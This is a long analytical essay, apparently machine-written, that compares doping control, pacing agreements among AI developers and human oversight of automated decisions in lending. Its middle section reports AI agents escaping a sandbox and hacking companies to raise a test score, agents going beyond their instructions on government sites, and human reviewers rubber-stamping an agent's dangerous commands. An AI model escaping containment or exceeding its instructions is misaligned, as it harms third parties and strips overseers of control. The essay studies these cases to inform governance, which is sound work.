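Sports bodies made progress against doping when they found ways to catch athletes whom tests at competitions missed. Athletes can take steroids months before an event to build muscle, and the drug may have left the body by the day they compete. From around 1990 athletics officials began regular testing outside competitions, and athletes now have to say where testers can find them. No one has broken Natalya Lisovskaya's 1987 world record in the women's shot put since then. The collapse of the communist sports programmes, some of which had organised doping, probably also helps explain why the record still stands.

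The athlete biological passport, which WADA launched in 2009, records an athlete's blood values over several years. Experts look for changes that natural variation is unlikely to explain, so they can catch a doper without finding the drug. In cycling, abnormal blood values became much rarer after the sport introduced its passport. The evidence from athletics is weaker. Raphael Faiss and colleagues estimated from blood samples that 18% of endurance athletes at the 2011 world championships had doped their blood, compared with 15% in 2013, a difference that could be due to chance. In a 2011 study, Michael Ashenden and colleagues gave ten volunteers small, frequent doses of EPO, and the passport software flagged none of them.

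Testers also keep samples for up to ten years and test them again as methods improve. Retests from the 2012 London Olympics uncovered 73 further violations, and athletes lost 31 medals as a result. An athlete who doped in 2012 therefore risked being caught by a test that did not yet exist. However, the clean athletes who later received those medals had already missed the podium and much of the money that came with it.

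Whistleblowers exposed some of the largest schemes. The case against Lance Armstrong grew stronger after Floyd Landis, a former teammate, described the team's doping methods in 2010. In 2014, Yuliya Stepanova, a Russian runner, and Vitaly Stepanov, who had worked for Russia's anti-doping agency, told a German broadcaster about systematic doping in their country. Grigory Rodchenkov, who had run the Moscow laboratory, later described how officials swapped samples through a hole in a laboratory wall during the 2014 Winter Olympics. Richard McLaren, a law professor who investigated for WADA, reported in 2016 that the state's scheme had involved or benefited more than 1,000 athletes. The Russian case also showed a weakness of the passport and retests, which both depend on honest laboratories.

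In both countries, the riders and runners involved had known about the doping for years, but accurate information had much more effect once it reached people with the power to ban athletes. Those in charge may prefer not to know, however. Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp (2016) add spectators to the doping game and find that organisers have less reason to look for doping if spectators abandon a sport after a scandal. In their model, publishing how testing is done is necessary to solve this problem, but not enough.

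### A competition that permits drugs

On 24 May 2026, 42 athletes competed in swimming, sprinting and weightlifting at the first Enhanced Games in Las Vegas. According to the organisers, 38 of them had taken banned substances under medical supervision over eight weeks. *Enhanced Games* (Muller, 2026) reports that winners received $250,000 and that beating a world record earned another $1 million.

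If doping is permitted, both athletes dope and get 40 each, as the first row of the table shows. That is less than they would get if both were clean but more than they get under a weak ban, which is the best argument for the Enhanced Games. Medical supervision might strengthen that argument by reducing the damage to health, though health experts warned that some of the drugs could still shorten lives.

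The organisers had predicted several world records, but there was only one in 22 events. The Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev finished the 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds faster than the official record. McDonald points out in *Sport or circus?* that he also wore a kind of swimsuit that has been banned for about 15 years, so the drugs may not explain the record. Three athletes who said they were clean won their events. One of them, the sprinter Fred Kerley, ran the 100 metres in 9.97 seconds, much slower than his best of 9.76.

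A Bangor University commentary (2026) argues that the Enhanced Games did not clearly show a dramatic advantage for enhanced athletes. That is fair, but the results are also poor evidence that the drugs do not work. Athletes were not randomly assigned to take drugs or stay clean, and Kerley was a former world champion. Eight weeks is also short compared with the years over which some athletes have doped. *Clean Athletes Stole the Show at the Enhanced Games* (Front Office Sports, 2026) reports 13 personal bests, which could reflect drugs, suits or a fast pool.

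Shares in the organising company fell from $9.70 at the close on 8 May, the day its stock-market merger was completed, to $5.36 soon after the event. In September Enhanced Group (2026) announced a plan to merge every ten shares into one. Athletes may be keener than investors. Hunter Armstrong, who won without doping, said that eight members of the US national swimming team had asked how to enter the next Games (Stewart, 2026, *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games, Getting Paid*). Since clean athletes can enter and win, their interest may have more to do with prize money than with any wish to dope.

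### How far doping resembles delegation

Doping helps an athlete only by putting them ahead of other athletes. If every sprinter runs 1% faster, the same people win and spectators see almost the same race, so the public loses very little from a successful ban. By contrast, a lender that saves $8 a file by automating keeps that saving even if every rival automates too, and may pass some of it on to borrowers. Hospitals that diagnose more patients correctly help those patients even if no hospital gets ahead of the others. A general ban on delegation would give up these benefits, so a rule-maker would have to separate harmful delegation from useful delegation, which sport rarely needs to do.

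Haugen argues that hard training is also a prisoner's dilemma for athletes, since they tire themselves out and gain no advantage over each other, but spectators may be glad that they do it. Competition that traps firms can likewise benefit their customers. It becomes a problem for everyone else when it also causes harm that prices do not reflect, such as a gradual loss of human control.

Haugen doubts that ordinary markets produce such dilemmas as often as sport does. Between two equal rivals, the dilemma arises only if the prize is more than twice the cost of the improvement, and profits in competitive markets are rarely so large. This argument is good for improvements that cost money but much weaker for delegation, which often lowers a firm's costs, so even a small gain in customers can be enough to create the dilemma.

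Doping also differs from lending in who is harmed. Clean athletes lose prizes to dopers, but the drug damages the body of the person who takes it, whereas most of the harm from a lender's delegation falls on others. In that respect, dopers have more reason than lenders to heed a warning. Many athletes doped anyway, which is strong evidence that knowing about a moderate harm is not enough to deter people when rivals can gain from ignoring it. It is weaker evidence about catastrophic harm, which almost none of the athletes in Connor's study would accept.

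Sport also has a rule-maker that can exclude people. A banned swimmer has no other Olympics to enter, and the Enhanced Games can offer money but not an official record. National regulators have similar power over lenders, which need permission to operate in a country. No organisation has that power over rival armed forces or over AI developers in different countries. Even in sport, WADA struggled when a government that was supposed to help police doping was running a doping scheme itself.

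Finally, once testers have stored a doped athlete's blood sample, neither the athlete nor the team can erase the evidence it may hold. An organisation that delegates decisions to AI usually keeps its own records and can change or delete them. A regulator could require lenders to deposit copies of their decision logs with an outside body, which could examine them years later. The logs would show which system recommended a refusal and how long the file was open, but not whether the loan officer had thought about the decision.

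## AI developers who say they would slow down together

In 2026 the companies building the most powerful AI systems warned that they could lose control of these systems. They kept building, but said they would slow down if their competitors did too. If they meant what they said, their conduct is evidence of how competitors respond to a danger they believe in.

These companies are delegating AI research to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay published in June, describes the company handing over a growing share of AI development. By May, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that the share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding tool. Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they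 did on average from 2021 to 2025, though they don't necessarily make eight times as much progress. An engineer who spends as long as before checking code now has an eighth of the time for each line.

*An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents did 3.1 days of work for every day its staff worked. OpenAI says people still choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and have the final say over scaling up, pausing or releasing a system (Fortune, 2026). Several teams have stopped holding sessions to help researchers with problems, because agents now give much of that help. People still make the decisions at the start and end of a project, but they increasingly judge work they did not do.

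Anthropic thinks this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people. In June it said that AI had not reached that point and might never.

### From a dropped pledge to a conditional one

Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause development if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on, an argument that a holdout in the lenders' prisoner's dilemma could also make.

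*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that in June the company instead said it expected to slow down or stop for a time if its leading competitors verifiably did the same. Several well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another.

This offer does not show whether Anthropic is in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. A player in an assurance game would make it because it prefers joint restraint to racing alone. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would make it too, since each player gains from a joint deal as long as it can catch the other cheating. The offer also required no sacrifice from the company in June, because nobody had a way to verify a pause.

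On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test.

That month, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which described each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. The signatories included senior leaders such as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Kaplan. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

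John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that developers might need to coordinate. Common knowledge can help in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

The calls became more direct in September. Pachocki wrote on 6 September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Days later, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also thought the Hugging Face break-in suggested that a more capable group of agents, if just as badly aligned, could cause catastrophic damage. He feared that such a group might be able to take over the entire internet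 within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk also said that development needed to slow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

### What stopped and what carried on

Both leading companies paused or delayed some of their training. In the first stage of training, which developers call pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, it learns tasks such as writing code and solving problems.

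| Company and date of announcement | What it paused or delayed | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models, for two weeks; its largest planned run, with no end date | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Anthropic, by 2 September | Some advanced training, temporarily | Concern about rogue agents |
| OpenAI, late September | Training of its latest models, until it had more safeguards | Agents acting beyond their instructions |
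| Anthropic, 30 November | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

TechSpot reports that in August OpenAI also suspended research in which frontier models ran code or used the internet, then restarted some of it under tighter controls. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune. The company added monitoring that increased the computing needed for the work it covered by about 20%. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down. About two weeks later, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had paused some training too.

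OpenAI's September pause was its second in three months. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the pause came hours after the company disclosed that agents searching government websites had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online.

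Both companies stayed in the market. A company that pauses its riskiest training can still sell models it has already trained. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra three days before Pachocki's warning. Two days after the warning, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. By November, Epoch AI was testing newer models from both companies, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

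OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence that a company will slow down because of a shared danger. Its own agents had broken into other companies' systems, which exposed it to lawsuits, regulatory action and embarrassment, so it had selfish reasons to stop and look for the fault. Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that no security incident, or credible concern of one, prompted the delay. But one of the delay's main purposes was to secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and Anthropic itself would be harmed if someone stole them.

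### Steps that one company can take alone

Amodei's September plan began with embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods and finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for anyone else. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

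A company can give evaluators access without slowing down, so it can easily take this step alone. The step is still useful because evaluators could do the checking that Anthropic's June offer depended on.

A second step would slow development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), sets out principles for a law, including a waiting period before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. It suggests 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait on its own as an experiment.

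In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would postpone these by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The six-week delay in pretraining would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic did not stop its other research and can use the time to improve the methods that go into the next model. All these figures are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks it slightly understates the effect of the pretraining delay.

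Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, since a delay that uses up much of a company's lead may hardly change when the danger arrives. This is why a company hesitates to slow down alone.

Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic had been a listed company for less than two weeks, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the essay appeared, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence of their views, however. Shareholders may have thought the steps too small to matter, or liked the prospect of a law that would also slow Anthropic's rivals.

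### A limit that every developer could use

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

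To agree on a limit, developers need a common measure. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. Developers could promise not to train a model with a perplexity below some number until they had better ways to monitor such a model.

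On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledging that they gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's scores on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Each company thus gave up some secrecy, a small but real sacrifice. Formal race models give different results on whether such openness makes a race safer.

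Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but argued that perplexity makes a poor limit by itself. Developers calculate it before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable. They could also game it, and a perplexity limit would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved at about half the speed of the best ones (52%, 95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, freezing perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over directly, especially if developers put all their effort into the methods still allowed.

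The larger gap in OpenAI's proposal is enforcement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or provide a penalty. Constantin also reports OpenAI's argument that cautious companies fall behind without shared rules. OpenAI said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" but gave no figure.

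### Would a joint pause be legal?

American antitrust law might prohibit the agreement that developers would need to make a pause work. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without hearing any justification. Felstead explains that a joint pause has the form of an agreement to limit output, because competitors would promise each other not to develop or release products.

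The legal risk of a coordinated slowdown depends on how it is arranged. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal agreement but may still look like joint restraint. A formal agreement carries the most risk, because a prosecutor would use the commitments, checks and penalties that make it effective to prove that it existed.

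A safety defence might not succeed. When an association of engineers argued that competition on price would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers would still have to weigh the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. A law that required developers to stop at specified thresholds would largely remove the problem, because companies would be complying with the law rather than conspiring.

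The companies treat this obstacle differently. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were legally challenging and would need government support. Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. As Kaplan describes the perplexity proposal, each company would adopt the common limits individually. This partly avoids the problem, but it also leaves each company free to abandon the limits.

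### China, the White House and shareholders

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the administration's main objection in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If that is true, a pause by American companies alone would make the United States a holdout. But Bessent gave no evidence for this claim about China's intentions, and a conditional offer to pause could test it. In late September, President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers and coordinate efforts to keep AI safe. Soon afterwards, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

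A few days later, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord providing for internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It is voluntary and creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. The accord deals with how carefully companies work, and a company could satisfy its auditors and directors without slowing down.

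The Associated Press article on ABC News's site lists profit among the barriers to a coordinated slowdown, and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record share offerings. OpenAI postponed its offering for the year while it continued its safety work. Anthropic called for the option of a pause while it was preparing to go public, and went ahead with its offering in November. Its future shareholders will have a say in how much of a lead it can give up.

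### The critics

A company that fears its own product could stop making it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but said the company was trying its best.

Anthropic argues that a company that paused alone would change who was in front without making anyone safer. This is a good argument against stopping forever in a field with many equal rivals, but it is weaker for one of the two or three leaders, because the others are racing partly to match its speed. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic hopes to draw its rivals into a race to the top on safety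 but also draws them into a race to superintelligence.

Other critics, including Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, suspect the companies of making these appeals to protect their own position. A pause could keep the current leaders ahead, and a large company can pay for audits more easily than a start-up. Felstead also warns that a safety exemption must not become cover for ordinary collusion. However, a limit on the most capable models would restrict the leaders first, and smaller companies could use the time to catch up.

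The companies' lobbying suggests a different kind of insincerity, which is wanting credit for caution without its burdens. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company with that motive would have had good reason to fight the proposals, while one that wanted rules to put its smaller rivals at a disadvantage would have had little.

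Lifland believes the leaders are sincere enough but ask for too little. Amodei still considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" and hopes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Lifland expects making superintelligence safe to take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so the main task is a deal with China. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume slowly if negotiations fail. They disagree mostly about how hard alignment is.

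### What the warnings changed

The companies' leaders seem to have learned more from events than from warnings. Amodei and Altman had both heard the general warning for years, and neither of their companies had paused because of it. Amodei wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about their dangers. He changed his mind because of the acceleration and the break-in of 2026. Altman described the break-in as the first security breach that had felt "visceral".

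The commercial incentives changed much less. A company that slows down alone still falls behind its competitors, and models that can do research are worth more than those that can't. But Amodei describes one way caution can benefit a company. Anthropic asks recruits who chose it for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the method but suspects some candidates name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. The method should work best for practices that are easy to copy, such as giving evaluators access, and worst for a long delay.

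The warnings did most to improve the chance of an agreement. A year earlier, a company that wanted to slow down could only guess whether its rivals did too. By December 2026 their leaders had said publicly that they did, and two of the companies had published the same measurement of their progress. In September OpenAI had promised to work with other developers on common standards "with or without government support". But The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported in the autumn that Altman was still taking staff through three competing proposals for pacing. When Kaplan replied in December, the companies had not yet agreed on a limit that an evaluator could check.

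## What changes the payoffs

AI developers that offer to slow down together still have a reason to cheat if nobody can check on them. The ten lenders with *g* = 6 and *c* = 1 have the same problem, since each gains 5 by delegating no matter what the others do. A lender does best by holding back only if delegating would lose it more than 5, through a fine or because its rivals would respond by delegating in future.

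### Fines

A fine deters a firm if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the firm's gain from breaking the rule. For a gain of 5, the fine must exceed 50 if inspectors catch one breach in ten, or 10 if they catch half. Once the fine is high enough, all ten firms hold back, nobody pays it, and each finishes at 0 instead of −4.

Slow enforcement raises the fine needed to deter a lender. A lender that gains 5 a quarter and first meets an inspector after four years has already gained 80, so even a fine it was sure to receive would have to exceed 80. Raising the fine makes little difference once it exceeds what a firm can pay. A start-up with assets of 20 cannot pay a fine of 50 or one of 500, so a regulator would have to inspect it more often or threaten its licence.

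In the tipping-point game, the rule could be temporary. When all ten lenders have delegated, a lender that stops alone loses 3.9. An expected penalty of 4 would get all ten to stop, and the government could then remove the penalty, because a lender that went back to delegating alone would lose 1.5. But this works only while lenders can still rehire loan officers.

### How soon rivals find out

Competitors that meet repeatedly can also punish each other without a regulator, by delegating permanently once one of them cheats. In the first table's game between two lenders, a lender that cheats gains 2 in the current round (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). If it values each round's payoff at a fraction *d* of the previous round's, the later losses add up to 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which exceeds the gain if *d* is more than one half.

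If the rival discovers the cheating only after *L* rounds, the cheater gets the extra 2 in each of those rounds. Restraint then lasts only if *d* raised to the power *L* is at least one half.

| Value of the next round relative to this one | Longest delay in discovery that still deters cheating |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 round |
| 0.8 | 3 rounds |
| 0.9 | 6 rounds |
| 0.99 | 68 rounds |

A lender close to bankruptcy cares little about next year, so it may cheat even if its rivals would notice at once. False alarms can also end an agreement. If monitoring wrongly reports a breach in one round out of 20 and punishment is permanent, the agreement will last 20 rounds on average, even if nobody cheats.

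Both lenders know from the start what they will lose by delegating, so telling them again would change nothing. Their restraint depends on how soon each learns what the other has done. Accurate information about conduct can therefore support restraint even where accurate information about consequences does not. The biological passport gave sports bodies this kind of information, and embedded evaluators could do the same for an agreement on pacing.

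### What lasting commons have in common

The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared a pasture, a fishery or an irrigation system for generations without ruining it. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. The official who fined offenders kept half of the fines. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. Anyone who took a good spot out of turn would meet the person whose turn it was, so monitoring took almost no effort.

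Ostrom also ran laboratory experiments with James Walker and Roy Gardner. Groups that could talk but not punish came much closer to the best joint result than groups that could not talk, and groups that chose their own system of fines did best. This is evidence that agreements can change behavior even when nobody enforces them, though the players were students with little at stake.

The lasting communities had several features in common, and organisations that use AI have only some of them.

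| Feature | Lenders in one country | Rival armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows who belongs | Yes, through licences | Mostly, apart from armed groups |
| Members can see breaches | They see response times but not how officers review files | Rarely, because the breach may be in software |
| A first offence brings a small penalty | Yes, if a regulator imposes it | Hard to arrange, since retaliation can escalate |
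| Those under the rules help to write them | Yes, through consultation | Yes, but in consensus talks one state can block a rule |
| A higher authority supports the rules | Yes, though antitrust law limits private agreements | No |

When the first penalty is small, a mistaken accusation does little harm and the agreement survives it. Lenders could also start with small penalties, but they can't monitor each other as easily as Alanya's fishers can. Armed forces are worse off on nearly every row of the table.

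Two other differences matter at least as much. The villagers of Törbel depended on the pasture they protected, whereas much of the harm from automated lending falls on people outside the industry. Their technology also changed slowly enough for them to adjust a rule over decades. A fine that outweighs the gain from delegating this year may be too small next year if AI becomes much cheaper. Ostrom's groups had between 50 and 15,000 members, so the number of lenders is not itself an obstacle. But Ostrom chose many of the cases because they had lasted, so they show that self-government is possible but not how often it fails.

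### Leakage

A rule that covers only some competitors can push activity towards the rest. Economists call this leakage, a term they use mostly for factories that move to countries with weaker climate rules.

Suppose ten lenders each automate 100 decisions a day, and a new rule stops eight of them from doing so. If 240 of the 800 affected borrowers switch to the two lenders the rule doesn't cover, the number of automated decisions falls by 560 instead of 800, a leakage rate of 30%. Those two lenders now earn more from delegating, while the other eight have lost customers and have a reason to lobby for repeal. If only one exchange adopted batch auctions, it would similarly risk losing its fastest traders.

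A government can reduce leakage by applying its rule according to where the customer is instead of where the firm is. The European Union's AI Act covers a foreign company if people in the EU use its system's output, so a lender with EU customers cannot avoid the Act by moving its servers abroad. This approach does not protect a European manufacturer that competes in Asia with rivals that let AI run their factories. The Act also exempts military systems, where competition between states is strongest.

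Activity can also leak within a firm. Staff may switch to using a forbidden chatbot on their own laptops, or managers may relabel an automated decision as a recommendation and have someone sign it.

### Two European laws

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Companies may still automate such decisions if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents or another law allows it. In the first two cases, the person can demand that a human intervene. But people have to know about that right to use it, and nearly two in five Dutch residents did not, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

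In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly for failing to inform drivers properly and partly for automatically blocking their accounts between 2018 and 2022. The software blocked accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber has stopped the practice and appealed.

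The fine was about 1.85% of Uber's yearly turnover, and the legal maximum is 4%. A company that saved 1% of turnover a year through illegal automation would save the equivalent of the maximum fine in four years. Employing people to check blocked accounts probably costs far less than 1% of turnover, so a fine of this size could deter a company that expected to pay it. But a company has reason to doubt that it will. Drivers complained in 2020, and the fine came six years later. PPC Land reports that the Dutch authority imposed fines in 0.03% of its cases between 2018 and 2023, although many of those cases may have involved no serious breach. It also reports that courts have annulled, or companies are contesting, close to 40% of all GDPR fines by value. If courts annulled 40% of the fines in the ten-firm example, the fine would have to rise from 50 to 83.

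Another case against Uber concerned what counts as human involvement. Uber said that a specialist team investigated fraud alerts and two employees had to agree before it deactivated a driver. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a Dutch law firm's summary, reports that the court accepted this as meaningful human intervention. In April 2023 the appeal court disagreed, finding the reviews little more than a "purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court (2023), a London barristers' chambers. Uber then failed to comply with the ruling. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records a penalty of €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day. At that rate, a year of non-compliance would cost about €1.5 million, a trivial sum for a company with a turnover of €44.5 billion.

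In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 to let companies automate certain decisions even where a person could have made them. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, found that governments appeared to have dropped this change from an early compromise text. The governments agreed their position on the wider package in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

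Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or job applicants. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it (*Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, 2026). Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to trained staff with enough authority. Neither article requires anyone to approve each decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that well-run oversight by a person on the loop under Article 14 may protect people better than a person in the loop who only clicks "approve".

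These duties have not yet begun. They were due to start for lending and hiring systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The European Parliament research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) attributes the delay partly to technical standards that were not ready. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) notes that the public case for the amendment also included "protecting Europe's competitiveness". Fear of leakage can therefore help delay a rule before any business has moved, although the missing standards would have been a problem even without foreign competition.

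### Approval without judgement

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green argues that all three approaches rest on the assumption that people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, and that most research contradicts it.

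People sometimes trust algorithms too much and sometimes too little. Police officers in London judged facial-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants, and sometimes their overrides were harsher for black defendants than for white ones with the same score. Green reports an exception in Pennsylvania, where staff at a child-welfare office overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

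Green also objects that a human reviewer makes a bad system easier to adopt and gives its owners someone to blame. Detroit police, for example, arrested a man because of a wrong facial-recognition match. The chief blamed sloppy investigators, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Reviewers also do poorly in a newer study of much better AI. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used its coding agent and approved or refused the agent's commands. At one point the researchers replaced a routine request with a clearly dangerous one, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for replacing approvals with an automated check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and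 people with more to lose might do better. Still, one would expect refusals to decline over a session when nearly every request is harmless, and in ordinary use people approve 97% of requests.

A reviewer who often disagrees with the system may not be exercising good judgement either. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice, which was fair for some and discriminatory for others. The professionals followed the advice 55% of the time, whether or not it was biased. An auditor who looked only at how often they disagreed would have thought they were using their own judgement, but their oversight gave no protection against the bias.

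### Rules that test judgement

A law that requires only an officer's signature leaves the competition between lenders intact. An officer who reads a file for ten minutes costs the lender $8, while one who signs after 20 seconds costs it 27 cents, so the lender whose officers read the files is now the holdout. If a rule made every lender pay for real review, none would gain an advantage by skimping on it.

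Regulators therefore need to measure something harder to fake than a signature. Under the Dutch authority's 2025 guidance on Article 22, reviewers must consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to the summary in Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. That standard is sensible, but an inspector cannot observe what a reviewer considered.

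An officer could record a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this, and also recommends that officers write down their reasons whether they agree or disagree with the AI. Lenders often ask for reasons only when an officer overrules the system, which makes agreeing easier. Green accepts that deciding first can improve people's use of algorithms. But deciding first takes as long as working without AI, so a lender might require it only for large loans and a random sample of the rest.

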